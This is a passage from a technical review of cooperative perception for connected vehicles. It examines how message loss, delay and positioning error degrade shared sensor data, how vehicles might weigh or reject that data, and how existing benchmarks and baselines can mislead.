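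A method with a short memory copes well with independent losses. If a link drops half of its messages independently, the chance that the last three were all lost is only 12.5%, so the memory usually contains something recent. After a four-frame outage, however, no map in the memory includes a message received directly from that collaborator. At most, the memory holds a prediction carried over from an earlier message. A pedestrian who stepped into the roadside unit's view during the outage would be missing from it.

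### Filling gaps in a damaged message

*LR-V2X* (October 2026) tries to repair messages that arrive incomplete. Each collaborator compresses its feature map to a grid of 16 by 32 positions with 64 numbers at each, 128 KB in total. This is 64 times smaller than the uncompressed map, but sending it at 1.6 Mbps would still take about two thirds of a second, and the tests include no delay.

The ego vehicle repairs the map in two steps. A decoder first enlarges the grid and spreads the surviving values into the gaps around them, which gives a complete but coarse map. A second network then refines this map using the surviving parts of the message and the ego vehicle's own map. The second network trains on complete messages with random noise added to the coarse map, so it learns to correct errors in that map without examples of lost packets.

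In the main test, the researchers removed each grid position independently with 90% probability. The table compares the results with those of CodeFilling, which sends messages of the same size made of entries from a shared codebook. V2X-Real is a set of real recordings, and its scores are averages over vehicles, pedestrians and trucks.

| What the ego vehicle uses | DAIR-V2X, AP@0.5 | DAIR-V2X, AP@0.7 | V2X-Real, mAP@0.5 | V2X-Real, mAP@0.7 |
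|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own sensors only | 59.3 | 49.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 |
| LR-V2X, no loss | 76.2 | 57.7 | 45.0 | 27.8 |
| LR-V2X, 90% loss | 66.9 | 53.4 | 38.6 | 24.2 |
| CodeFilling, 90% loss | 60.9 | 50.6 | 36.7 | 23.2 |

With 90% of each message missing, cooperation still seems to improve average scores on both datasets. On V2X-Real, however, LR-V2X detected pedestrians less well than the ego vehicle alone, with an AP@0.5 of 12.2 compared with 30.9. The pattern of the ego vehicle's scores suggests that its vehicle and pedestrian columns may be swapped, but the other column gives 17.2, which is still higher than 12.2. The average rises only because vehicle detection improves so much.

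The DAIR-V2X results are hard to interpret for another reason. Overall AP@0.7 is higher with the damaged messages than for the ego vehicle alone, yet the ego vehicle alone scores higher in each of the three distance ranges. The late-fusion results on this dataset also look wrong. They are identical to the ego vehicle's in every distance range, but the overall scores are exactly 7, 7 and 6 points higher at the three IoU thresholds.

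The repair depends heavily on the ego vehicle's own view. In a test without packet loss, giving the second network the ego vehicle's map raised AP at an IoU threshold of 0.3 from 67.3 to 78.9, far more than any other input did. The map is useful where both observers see the same street, but it can't help behind the building, where the ego vehicle most needs the message.

### Losses that come in bursts

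When grid positions are lost independently, the ones that arrive are scattered across the whole map. Even at a 90% loss rate, there is a 93% chance that at least one of a given position and its 24 nearest neighbors arrives. Losing real packets would leave larger gaps, because each position takes up 256 bytes. A 2,100-byte packet like those in the CooperScene tests would therefore carry about eight positions, probably next to each other.

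*LR-V2X* includes a test with larger gaps, where blocks of neighbouring positions disappear together. AP@0.7 on DAIR-V2X fell from 53.4 to 51.9, still ahead of CodeFilling at 51.5. F-Cooper scored slightly higher, at 52.1, but its 8 MB messages would take about 40 seconds to send at 1.6 Mbps.

The paper calls this burst loss, but each burst affects a single frame. On a C-V2X link, repeated slot collisions can make bursts last much longer. The paper leaves these longer bursts to future work. They would be an especially severe test for LR-V2X because it has no memory of earlier frames.

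The average loss rate does not show whether messages are lost independently or in bursts. On a link that loses 20% of its messages, a gap of five or more frames starts about once every six and a half minutes if the losses are independent, but every two and a half seconds if messages are lost in groups of five. During a five-frame gap, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 7 metres without an update.

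## Deciding when to ignore shared data

The ego vehicle can ignore the data it receives. *CoAnchor* tested six other methods on V2V4Real with messages 200 milliseconds old and pose noise of 0.6 metres and 0.6 degrees. They scored between 32.0 and 37.7 in AP@0.7, while the ego vehicle alone scored 40.6. With any of the six, the vehicle would have done better on average by ignoring its collaborator.

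A simple argument suggests that cooperation need never make perception worse. The ego vehicle can always run a detector on its own sensor data. Suppose a selector compares that result with the cooperative one in every frame and keeps the better of the two. If L_ego and L_coop are the detection losses, which grow with every missed, false or misplaced object, the selected result has the loss

L = min(L_ego, L_coop) ≤ L_ego

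This holds however late, incomplete or misplaced the shared data are.

The difficulty is that calculating either loss requires the true positions of the objects, which a vehicle on the road does not have. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LinkDreamer*, therefore train a network to estimate the loss of each option. Such estimates can be wrong in both directions. Suppose cooperation helps in a share p of frames, lowering the loss by g, and does harm in the rest, raising it by h. If the selector accepts a share a of the helpful frames and a share b of the harmful ones, it lowers the average loss by

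G = p a g − (1 − p) b h

If 90% of frames are helpful (p = 0.9) and the benefit of a helpful frame equals the harm of a harmful one (g = h = 1), accepting everything gives G = 0.8. A selector that accepts 80% of the helpful frames and half of the harmful ones gives only 0.67, because it discards more good data than bad. If the harm is five times as large (h = 5), the same selector gives 0.47, while accepting everything gives 0.40. A selector rules out harm only if it accepts no harmful frames (b = 0), which it can guarantee only by rejecting every frame.

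The loss is also hardest to estimate where shared data are most valuable, in areas the ego vehicle cannot see, because it cannot check the data there against its own sensors. *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026) treats objects that are fully invisible to the ego vehicle as a key reason to cooperate. At the junction, the ego vehicle's sensors return the same view of the building whether or not a pedestrian is standing behind it.

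### What the ego vehicle can check

A vehicle can decide whether to ignore shared data partly from information in the message, such as the measurement times and uncertainties in ETSI's object lists. The message's age limits how far an object can have moved but does not show whether it has, so a rule that rejects everything older than 300 milliseconds would discard correct positions for parked cars. Reported pose uncertainty helps only if it is accurate, and it is too small when RTK satellite positioning uses the wrong wavelength counts.

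Objects that both vehicles see provide a more direct test. To compare their predicted and current states, *CoAnchor* calculates

d² = vᵀ S⁻¹ v

where v is the difference between the two states and S is its expected covariance. It accepts the match if d² is below a fixed limit. For a position with two coordinates, a limit of 5.99 accepts 95% of correct matches. If the expected error is 0.5 metres on each axis, this allows a difference of 1.2 metres. But if the true error is 1 metre, the same test rejects 47% of correct matches. Overstating the error has the opposite effect. With an expected error of 2 metres, the test accepts boxes that are almost 5 metres out of place.

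If the vehicle and a roadside unit agree on the positions of ten cars they can both see, the relative pose is probably right, so a pedestrian whom only the roadside unit can see should also appear in the right place. But this agreement doesn't show whether the roadside unit mistook a bin for a pedestrian, or whether the pedestrian has since walked away. *CoAnchor* keeps the objects it cannot check, projects them to the current time and fuses them, so it retains false detections as well as real hidden objects.

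A second collaborator with a view behind the building could settle the matter. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, developed a method for this called SABER. They designed it against attacks, but the calculation also works for faults. Let q be the probability that an object exists, estimated from everyone except the collaborator under assessment, and let d be 1 if that collaborator reports the object and 0 if it does not. The collaborator's consistency c and the weight w of this evidence are

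c = d q + (1 − d)(1 − q)

w = λ |2q − 1|

where λ is a constant. Silence counts as evidence against an object only if the collaborator declares that it can see the place. Otherwise, a vehicle whose own view is blocked would count against a real pedestrian.

If only the roadside unit can see behind the building, q stays at 0.5 and w is zero, so the method can neither confirm nor reject the unit's report. Agreement among collaborators also cannot reveal an error in the ego vehicle's own pose.

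SABER keeps a separate record for each object as well as an overall score for each collaborator. With only the overall score, a roadside unit that correctly reports twenty cars would keep a high score while repeatedly reporting a pedestrian who is not there.

### A hidden pedestrian or a ghost object

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 50 km/h and is 20 metres from the pedestrian's path when the roadside unit's report arrives. It takes 0.3 seconds to react and can brake at up to 8 m/s².

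If the vehicle ignores a correct report of a pedestrian, it might not see the pedestrian until they are 10 metres ahead, and would then hit them at 36 kilometres per hour. If it acted on the report at 20 metres, it could stop in time by braking at 6 m/s². In *CooperDrive*'s tests, sharing detections reduced the braking needed to avoid a crash to one fifth of what it was without sharing.

Now suppose the pedestrian has already walked away, so the report describes a ghost object. Ignoring it does no harm, but braking at 6 m/s² could be dangerous. If another car is following one second behind, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², it hits the ego vehicle at about 26 kilometres per hour.

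The better choice depends on the probability r that the report is correct and on the costs of the two mistakes. Braking is worthwhile if

r × C_miss > (1 − r) × C_brake

If hitting a pedestrian counts as 100 times as bad as a needless hard stop, the vehicle should brake whenever r, the probability that a report is correct, exceeds about 1%. If one report in 50 were correct, it should brake for all 50, even though 49 of the stops would be needless. A selector trained to maximize AP won't necessarily learn this rule, because AP does not account for how much worse one error is than the other.

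If the message arrives earlier, the vehicle can brake more gently. From 35 metres away, it can slow to 30 kilometres per hour with normal braking before the pedestrian could come into view. At that speed it can stop within 7 metres, so it can wait for its own sensors to confirm the report. If the report describes a ghost object, the vehicle loses about a second and a half. In the 893 milliseconds that CoSDH's data took over C-V2X, the vehicle travels 12 metres, so a message sent when it is 40 metres away arrives too late for this response.

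### Ghost objects from accurate data

Ghost objects can appear even when no shared message is faulty. In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2025) simulated late fusion on a four-lane, five-kilometre motorway with 60 vehicles per kilometre. They varied the share of connected vehicles from 0 to 100% and ran more than 1,000 ten-second simulations. Every vehicle had five sensors with a range of 200 metres, and connected vehicles sent all their detections every 100 milliseconds. The simulation included packet loss but no delay.

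The tests used two levels of sensing noise. At 100 metres, the standard deviation of an object's measured position was 0.1 metres at the low level and 5 metres at the high level. GNSS error had a standard deviation of 0.5 or 2 metres. The ego vehicle grouped nearby detections into clusters, one for each supposed vehicle, then fused the detections in each cluster. An object counted as a ghost if it matched no real vehicle or lay more than 5 metres from the one it matched.

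With low noise, low GNSS error and half the vehicles connected, the ego vehicle located more than 97% of the others to within 5 metres, at distances of up to 300 metres. Ghosts still appeared, mostly at short range, where they are most likely to affect driving. The researchers trace them to a rule that one cluster cannot contain two detections from the same sender, which normally stops two neighbouring cars from being merged into one. If the ego vehicle groups its own detection with the wrong one of two nearby detections from a sender, the other cannot join the cluster and may remain as an extra vehicle.

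Raising GNSS error from 0.5 to 2 metres lowered the share of real vehicles found by only about 2% but clearly increased the number of ghosts. A test that counted only correct detections would have missed most of the harm.

*How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2026) gives ghost counts for the same motorway with half the vehicles connected. The counts are for 50-metre bands of distance from the ego vehicle. Each band covers road both ahead and behind, so it should contain about six real vehicles if the stated density covers all four lanes. With a GNSS error of 2 metres, the ego vehicle registered on average one vehicle too many per band when sensing noise was low and four too many when it was high. Under the same high noise, cooperation still raised the share of real vehicles found at short range from 50% to about 75%. Whether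 that is an improvement depends on how harmful missed vehicles are compared with ghosts.

The high-noise figures are probably too pessimistic for LiDAR. With a 5-metre standard deviation, many detections of real vehicles would be more than 5 metres from the vehicles' true positions and count as ghosts. The fusion step also keeps no information from earlier frames, so a ghost that lasts one frame counts as much as one that lasts ten seconds. A tracker that waits for several consistent detections would remove many brief ghosts, but it would respond later to a pedestrian who has just appeared.

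### Rejecting data, weighting them or keeping two outputs

Hard rejection discards a message or an object when a measure such as its age exceeds a limit. This is easy to test, but treats data just inside the limit as fully reliable and data just outside as worthless. *Agentic LinkDreamer* combines such limits with learned rules. In each frame, the ego vehicle can use only its own features, reuse the last features it received, predict the collaborator's current features, or request new data in a small or large message. Limits on delay and prediction uncertainty first exclude some options. The learned rules then choose from the rest, using inputs such as link quality, the age of the stored data and how much the collaborator's view is likely to add.

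Training can use the true losses because the recordings are labelled. The target for how much the collaborator adds is

g* = (L_ego − L_coop) / L_ego, limited to between 0 and 1

This target is zero both when cooperation makes no difference and when it does harm, so the selector cannot use that input to detect harmful data. It has to use the separate loss estimate for each option instead.

The researchers tested the selector on V2X-Real recordings of two moving vehicles. They simulated link failures based on the distance and obstacles between the vehicles. The table shows AP during those failures, on a scale of 0 to 100.

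| What the ego vehicle uses | AP@0.5 | AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own sensors only | 83.40 | 65.59 |
| The last received features, corrected for motion | 85.10 | 70.80 |
| Predicted features in every frame | 86.45 | 62.70 |
| The selector's choice | 90.95 | 73.31 |
| Current features, as if the link had not failed | 91.60 | 77.44 |

Always using the prediction performs better than relying on the ego vehicle alone at the lenient threshold, but worse at the strict one. Whether shared data is worth using can therefore depend on its purpose.

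The selector beats the ego vehicle alone by about 8 points at both thresholds. During a failure it can choose only among the first three rows, so its 4.5-point lead over the best of them in AP@0.5 is surprisingly large. Part of that lead may come from fine-tuning the detector on a mixture of all five kinds of input.

Learned weighting avoids an all-or-nothing choice. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CoDynTrust*, give each region that probably contains an object a trust score between 0 and 1 and multiply its features by that score. The sender estimates two kinds of uncertainty. A network output gives the noise in the data, and repeated runs with randomly disabled parts of the network show how unsure the model itself is. The ego vehicle averages the uncertainty u and the confidence s over two frames and calculates

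trust = f(s, u) × e^(−kΔt)

where f is a small network, Δt is the message age and k is 0.02. If Δt counts frames, which the paper does not specify, a region five frames old keeps 90% of its weight.

At an expected delay of 500 milliseconds, CoDynTrust reached an AP@0.7 of 0.637 on DAIR-V2X, compared with 0.496 for the ego vehicle alone. CoBEVFlow, which also moves features to their predicted positions but has no trust score, reached 0.621, so most of CoDynTrust's lead over the ego vehicle does not come from its trust score. In a separate test of CoDynTrust's components on DAIR-V2X, the trust score raised AP@0.7 by 0.7 percentage points and a new fusion module added another 1.0.

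The sender's confidence is a weak basis for trust because a false detection can be confident too. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *UECP*, weight features by the density of LiDAR points instead. A network predicts an uncertainty U for each cell, which is high where there are few points. Apart from a tiny constant and a mask for cells outside an observer's view, the weight of observer j is

λⱼ = (1 − Uⱼ) / Σ (1 − Uₖ)

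The ego vehicle adds the weighted sum to its own features, which remain the base of the result.

These weights express relative trust, so unlike Vadivelu and colleagues' attention weights, they cannot all be low at once. Behind the building, the ego vehicle has no points, so the roadside unit gets nearly all the weight even if only a few of its points fall on the pedestrian. This helps find the pedestrian, but a ghost object in the same place gets the same weight. Point density is also unrelated to the data's age and pose error. If a car has just driven away, the old map still has dense points where it stood.

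A vehicle can also keep its own detections as a separate output and add the shared ones with a label. If shared data can never delete or move the vehicle's own detections, cooperation cannot cause it to miss an object it would have found alone. This guarantee doesn't require estimating how trustworthy the shared data is, but shared data can still add ghost objects. Requiring the vehicle to confirm every shared object with its own sensors would prevent those added ghosts, but it would also reject real pedestrians hidden from those sensors.

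A separate single-vehicle output needs its own detector, which takes extra computing time, because switching off the shared input to a cooperative detector does not reproduce the single-vehicle result. When Liu and colleagues removed the collaborator's features from their cooperative detector during link failures, it scored 82.50 in AP@0.5 and 68.43 in AP@0.7, compared with 83.40 and 65.59 for the single-vehicle version.

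### Networks that rely too much on messages

A network that learns its own weights may learn to rely too heavily on messages. Ostendorf, Reiher and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* using nuScenes, a dataset of real drives by single cars. They created messages from the true labels, as if each object broadcast its own position, size, heading, speed and type. They then added errors to individual objects to represent the sender's faults, and to whole frames to represent errors in the ego vehicle's pose.

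The messages enter the network as a map with a blurred shape for each object. The strength of each shape depends on a confidence value, which falls as the standard deviation of the added noise rises. The network therefore knows how large the errors typically are but not the actual error. A learned gate sets how strongly the message features count in each area:

G = sigmoid(conv(F_sensors, F_messages))

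The table gives the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines average precision with errors in properties such as position and speed. The severe test adds errors with standard deviations of 1.5 metres and 17 degrees to each object and to the whole frame.

| Messages used in training | Test with exact messages | Test with severe noise |
|---|---|---|
| None (cameras only) | 0.39 | 0.39 |
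| Exact | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Low noise, with confidence | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| High noise, with confidence | 0.64 | 0.53 |

The network trained on exact messages kept using them when they became wrong, and its score dropped far below what the cameras achieve alone. Training with high noise prevented this drop but lowered the score by 0.26 points when the messages were exact.

Missing messages had a similar effect. In another test, only vehicles that could plausibly carry a radio could send messages. A network trained with messages from all of these vehicles scored 0.69 when they all sent messages and 0.34 when only a quarter did, which is lower than the score with cameras alone. The network had probably learned to treat a missing message as evidence that no vehicle was there. Randomly removing a quarter of the messages during training raised the score of 0.34 to 0.44.

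The severe test is much harsher than normal driving, because a frame error of 17 degrees shifts the reported position of a car 50 metres away by 15 metres. Other parts of the study are too easy. The confidence value always matches the true noise level, which a real receiver cannot ensure. No experiment varies the confidence input separately, so it is unclear how much it helps beyond training with noise. The dataset also labels only objects that the car's own sensors could detect, so the network could learn to check messages against those sensors' data, which does not help with a pedestrian behind a building.

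### What statistical guarantees assume

Unlike these learned weights, conformal prediction comes with a guarantee. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) describes it as a mainstream way to quantify uncertainty. The developer takes labelled examples that the model did not train on and scores how badly the model's output fits each true answer. The 95th percentile of those scores becomes a threshold. For a new case, the system returns every answer that scores below the threshold, and this set contains the true answer with a probability of at least 95%.

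*UNCAP* (2025) uses the method to calibrate uncertainty about each detected object, and its vehicles share only detections that reliably reduce the ego vehicle's uncertainty. The guarantee has the form

P(true class is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the accepted error rate. It concerns the class of an object, so it does not establish that using the shared detection gives a better result than ignoring it.

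The guarantee also assumes that the calibration examples and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) makes this assumption for its fixed thresholds and uses a separate method for data that drift over time. A guarantee calibrated on open roads would not cover a drive between tall buildings, where satellite positioning is much worse. The 95% is an average over all cases, so if hidden pedestrians make up 1% of them, the system could be wrong about every one and still meet its guarantee.

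Establishing whether a sender is trustworthy takes time. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) proves that a robot eventually classifies each neighbour correctly as trustworthy or not, provided that it keeps receiving trust observations indefinitely. A trustworthy neighbour is one whose observations average above 0.5. Suppose a roadside unit's true average is 0.6 and each message gives one independent observation between 0 and 1. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, a car then needs about 150 messages to establish with 95% confidence that the average is above 0.5. At ten messages a second, that takes 15 seconds, by which time a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour has covered 208 metres and probably passed the junction. Positioning errors that last for many frames would make the observations dependent and lengthen the wait.

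## What tests on recorded data show, and what they miss

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from tests in which researchers take recorded or simulated scenes, add delay or pose noise to the collaborators' data in steps, and plot AP against the size of the fault. Tang and colleagues, for example, tested CoST with delays of 0 to 500 milliseconds and, in separate runs, with growing position or heading noise. The break-even point is where the falling curve meets the flat single-vehicle baseline.

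These tests are open-loop, meaning they score a detector's output on recorded data but the output does not steer a vehicle. Every method is therefore tested on the same traffic, but the score cannot show whether a misplaced bounding box would have caused a crash. Of the 106 studies Wan and colleagues reviewed, 67 used synthetic datasets and three ran real-world experiments. Only one simulation study included a network simulator.

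### Choices that change the result

A model trained with the tested fault usually beats one trained on clean data, whatever their designs. *RCP-Bench* (Du, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested camera-based methods, including AttFuse, a fusion network that uses attention. Randomly withholding collaborators' data during training raised AttFuse's average AP@0.5 under camera faults from 16.0 to 27.6. None of the seven other cooperative methods scored that high with normal training. Comparing methods trained with different noise therefore gives little evidence about which design is better.

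Many tests give every message the same delay, so a network can learn a constant shift. On a real link, the delay varies. Wu and colleagues found that C-V2X throughput and packet loss fluctuated as their vehicles moved and competed for the channel. Suppose two links have the same average delay of 200 milliseconds, but one delays every message by 200 milliseconds, while the other delays 90% of messages by 100 milliseconds and the rest by 1.1 seconds. For a car at 50 kilometres per hour, uncorrected boxes on the first link are 2.8 metres out of place and fail at an IoU threshold of 0.5. On the second link, 90% of the boxes are 1.4 metres out of place and pass, while the rest are 15 metres out.

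The measured benefit of sharing also depends on whether collaborators count as objects to detect. A collaborator sends its own pose, so the ego vehicle can draw a box around it without detecting it. Suppose a scene contains ten other cars, two of which are collaborators. Alone, the ego vehicle finds five of the eight ordinary cars and neither collaborator. With shared data, it finds six of the eight and both collaborators. Recall rises from 0.50 to 0.80 if the collaborators count as objects, but only from 0.63 to 0.75 if they don't. Tang and colleagues count any vehicle that a connected observer detects, which leaves it unclear whether the collaborators themselves count.

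### Errors already in the recordings

Added noise combines with the pose errors that real recordings already contain. If the recorded relative position has an error with standard deviation σ₀ on each axis, and a test adds independent noise of σ, the total is

σ_total = √(σ₀² + σ²)

The plot shows only the added noise, σ, and leaves out σ₀, the error already in the recorded poses. Suppose σ₀ is 0.5 metres, close to the estimate for V2V4Real along its worse axis. If the researcher adds 0.2 metres of noise to each vehicle's position, which is 0.28 metres in relative position, the total error rises only from 0.50 to 0.57 metres. The share of otherwise perfect boxes for a 4.5-metre car that reach an IoU of 0.7 then falls from 27% to 22%. If the recorded poses were exact, the same added noise would lower that share from 100% to 59%.

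A flat curve on a real recording such as DAIR-V2X is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The score with no added error is still useful, as long as the errors already in the recording resemble those the vehicle will have on the road.

The timing mismatch of up to 50 milliseconds in V2V4Real has a similar effect. If either car's sensors can be ahead, a nominal delay of 100 milliseconds may be anywhere from 50 to 150. CooperScene reduced both problems by synchronizing the sensors to satellite time and matching the vehicles' LiDAR scans to the roadside unit's. Matched points were still about 0.2 metres apart in most frames.

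### Which single-vehicle result to beat

The choice of baseline can decide the outcome of the test. Wu and colleagues report two baselines for CooperScene. In one table, each car runs PointPillars or SECOND, two widely used detectors, on its own LiDAR data and scores 0.18 to 0.24 in mAP@0.5. In another, a car with a detector based on the newer BEVFusion scores 0.56 when the test compares boxes from above and 0.38 when it compares them in 3D.

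The next table shows how many of the six cooperative methods beat each baseline when the car collaborates over C-V2X with two other vehicles and the roadside unit. The first row uses the best single-car score at each threshold as the baseline.

| Single-vehicle baseline | Baseline mAP@0.3 / 0.5 / 0.7 | Methods above it at 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars or SECOND | 0.38 / 0.24 / 0.13 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
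| BEVFusion-based, 3D | 0.70 / 0.38 / 0.21 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| BEVFusion-based, from above | 0.78 / 0.56 / 0.31 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Cooperation over a real radio beats the first baseline with every method except V2VNet. It does not beat the last baseline with any method at the most lenient threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, only CoSDH beats the last baseline, and ERMVP ties with that baseline.

Choosing between these baselines requires knowing whether each score measures overlap (IoU) from above or in 3D, which Wu and colleagues state only for the BEVFusion-based results. The scores for the six cooperative methods were probably measured from above. With two other vehicles and an unlimited link, they range from 0.47 to 0.57 in mAP@0.7, and in the same setting the BEVFusion-based detector scores 0.56 from above and 0.30 in 3D. The PointPillars and SECOND scores could be of either type.

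The last row therefore probably has the right IoU type, but it has the wrong detector. With one other vehicle and an unlimited link, five of the six methods score only 0.54 to 0.56 mAP@0.5, no better than the BEVFusion-based detector on a single car. The radio cannot be the cause, so these methods must have weaker detectors. The labels may also favour BEVFusion, because Wu and colleagues used it to draft the boxes, which human annotators then corrected.

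The PointPillars and SECOND baseline, in contrast, seems too low. Adding just the roadside unit over an unlimited link appears to raise a car's score from about 0.2 to between 0.41 and 0.51, although the roadside unit alone scores only 0.09 to 0.11. Much of that rise probably comes from differences in the networks or their training. A fair baseline would be each method's own network, retrained without collaborators. Without that result, it is unclear how many of the six methods, when run over C-V2X, beat a car driving alone.

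Whether cooperation appears to help can depend on the IoU threshold, even without added delay or positioning error. Tang and colleagues compared eleven cooperative methods on DAIR-V2X with a vehicle using only its own sensors, which scored 0.540 in AP@0.5 and 0.466 in AP@0.7. All eleven beat it at the 0.5 threshold, but only CoST did at the stricter 0.7 threshold, scoring 0.473. The cooperative methods evidently detect more cars in these recordings but often locate them less accurately.

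An overall score also doesn't show where cooperation helps. In the same comparison, late fusion scores 0.403 overall in AP@0.7, well below the ego vehicle alone. But for cars 50 to 100 metres away, it scores 0.360 and the ego vehicle 0.316. The loss comes from nearer cars, especially those within 30 metres, where late fusion scores 0.473 and the ego vehicle 0.609. A vehicle might therefore benefit from using shared boxes only for distant objects.

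### What the robustness benchmarks cover

*RCP-Bench* applies 14 faults to camera images from OPV2V and V2XSet, and 13 of them to DAIR-V2X. The faults include darkness, fog, blur and a camera that stops working. The only timing fault shifts collaborators' frames randomly forward or backward in time. A radio link can only make data older, so this test represents badly synchronized clocks better than transmission delay. The benchmark does not include pose errors or lost packets.

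The benchmark reports the share of its original AP that each method loses. With the timing fault, the eight cooperative methods lose 17 to 28% of their AP@0.5 on OPV2V. Late fusion loses the largest share but still scores highest, at about 49. AttFuse falls from 37.1 to about 29.7 and CoBEVT from 40.5 to 33.4, so both score below the ego vehicle alone, which scores 35.7. A ranking by relative loss would not show that these two methods had fallen below the ego vehicle. In AP@0.7, the ego vehicle beats five of the eight methods even on clean data.

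*RCP-Bench* also separates faults in the ego vehicle from faults in its collaborators. When only the collaborators' cameras were too dark, six of the seven methods tested scored below the clean single-vehicle result, and late fusion practically matched it. In another test, the researchers combined the timing fault with each of the 13 others, a step towards testing the joint faults that most studies omit.

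*CooTest* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for failures. It alters recorded scenes with delay, spatial misalignment, two kinds of feature loss, rain, snow or fog, then checks whether the detections stay consistent with those from the unaltered scene. This approach, known as metamorphic testing, reduces the need to label new recordings by hand. The tool also chooses alterations likely to cause errors, and it found more failures than random choice did. All seven alterations exposed errors in the six models tested, and retraining on the altered scenes raised AP by an average of 6.7%.

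A delay can change the detections enough to fail a consistency check and still leave them better than those of the ego vehicle alone, so a failed check does not show the point at which cooperation stops helping. Guo and colleagues therefore also count the real objects that the ego vehicle detects alone but misses when it cooperates.

*Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) extends the approach with a tool that edits existing point clouds to generate new scenes. Such edits are harder for cooperative perception than for a single car because all the observers' data must remain consistent. For instance, a pedestrian added to the roadside unit's scan must also appear in the ego vehicle's scan if nothing blocks the vehicle's view.

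*AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) covers the widest range of communication faults but uses the simplest setting, a grid of 20 by 20 cells with four agents. It varies delay, packet loss, bandwidth, clock differences, stale memory and conflicting observations. The perception score, F1, combines precision and recall. It is 95.8 whether or not the agents communicate, so communication brings no benefit and there is no break-even point at which faults would cancel it. Stale or conflicting data lower the score to 14.0, while delays of up to 500 milliseconds and packet losses of up to 80% have no effect.

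Bansal and Gangwani explain the difference by the fusion rule, which keeps the larger value in each cell and so tolerates missing data but preserves false detections. This fits the packet loss result but does not explain why delay is harmless and stale memory is disastrous, since both supply an old view of the scene. That contrast probably comes from how the benchmark simulates the two faults, and it may not hold on real roads.

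Their proposed reporting standard is more useful for cooperative driving than these scores. It asks researchers to report clean performance, the loss under at least three faults, a full curve for at least one of them, changes in the ranking of methods, and the amount of data sent. For a method with performance P(0) without faults and P(s) at severity s, the loss is

drop = (P(0) − P(s)) / P(0)

The standard does not require a test without communication, although Bansal and Gangwani include one in their own tests. Without that test, readers can't tell whether a 10% drop leaves a method well above or well below the single-vehicle baseline.

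### Replaying recordings at real speed

Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *V2X-ReaLO*, ran cooperative perception live on a car and a roadside unit connected by Wi-Fi. The system produced detections ten times a second, which shows that a vehicle can exchange and fuse feature maps in real time. They present example images from this run but no accuracy scores.

The scores come from replaying V2X-Real recordings on one computer at their original speed, with delays the researchers had measured over Wi-Fi. This "online" test includes computing time and the irregular arrival of messages. The "offline" test uses synchronized data and poses. The table gives results for two cooperating vehicles, on a scale of 0 to 100. Xiang and colleagues report the ego vehicle's own score only for the online test.

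| What the ego vehicle uses | mAP@0.5, offline | mAP@0.5, online | Pedestrian AP@0.5, offline | Pedestrian AP@0.5, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own sensors only | – | 21.4 | – | 12.7 |
| Boxes (late fusion) | 22.8 | 16.6 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| Raw points (early fusion) | 28.5 | 17.5 | 17.1 | 8.3 |
| F-Cooper | 32.1 | 25.6 | 12.1 | 6.7 |
| AttFuse | 33.5 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 9.6 |
| V2X-ViT | 39.8 | 26.6 | 19.3 | 9.1 |

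In the online test, early and late fusion score below the ego vehicle alone. Every form of cooperation also makes pedestrian detection worse, although four of the five methods improve it in the offline test.

V2X-ViT loses the most accuracy, 13.2 points, and becomes less accurate than AttFuse. It takes 118 milliseconds to process each frame, longer than the interval between frames, so it cannot keep up with the sensors. Ordinary offline tests don't count this processing time because the replay pauses until the model finishes.

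Transmission delay alone cannot explain the losses. Late fusion loses 6.2 points even though its boxes arrive in only 10 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour moves 14 centimetres. Computing time, waiting for the next frame and differences in the poses could all contribute. Repeating the test with each factor switched off in turn would show how much each matters.

Cooperation with roadside units worked better. All five methods scored between 24.1 and 30.3 mAP@0.5, above the ego vehicle's 22.3. Xiang and colleagues suggest that delay causes more misalignment when both observers are moving.

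The Wi-Fi link was also far faster than the C-V2X link in CooperScene. It delivered an 840 KB feature map in 42 milliseconds, about 160 Mbps. At 1.6 Mbps, the same map would take 4.2 seconds. The online test therefore puts strict limits on computing time but understates the delay that a slower radio link would add.

### Faults with a common cause

Most tests vary delay and pose error in separate runs or draw them independently. But between tall buildings, the same walls can block both the collaborator's radio signal and the ego vehicle's view of the satellites, so delay and pose error tend to occur together.

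In the example with four small errors, a message age of 40 milliseconds and a sideways position error of 0.2 metres each kept the IoU of the car's box above 0.7. Testing them separately would show no failures, but together they lower the IoU to 0.64. If each fault affects 10% of messages and the two are independent, they coincide in 1% of messages. If the same buildings cause both, they can coincide in up to 10%.

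Treating linked faults as independent can make a remedy look better than it is. In one navigation task, Bansal and Gangwani had agents send every message twice. When 40% of messages were lost independently, the second copy raised the share of waypoints reached from 55 to 86%. They then used a two-state channel with the same average loss, which lost 2% of messages in its good state and 95% in its bad state. The second copy now raised the share only from 58 to 68%, because a bad period usually removed both copies. They tested only one combination of faults, packet loss with reduced bandwidth, and left the rest to future work because the number of combinations grows quickly.

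CooperScene has measured radio data and satellite receivers on every vehicle, but its C-V2X scores do not combine radio delay with the positioning errors a moving car would have had at the same moment. The researchers aligned the feature maps using corrected poses, which left those errors out. The dataset also lacks received signal strength, which would help distinguish a blocked signal from a congested channel. A realistic test should treat blockage and congestion differently, because congestion has no direct link to satellite reception.

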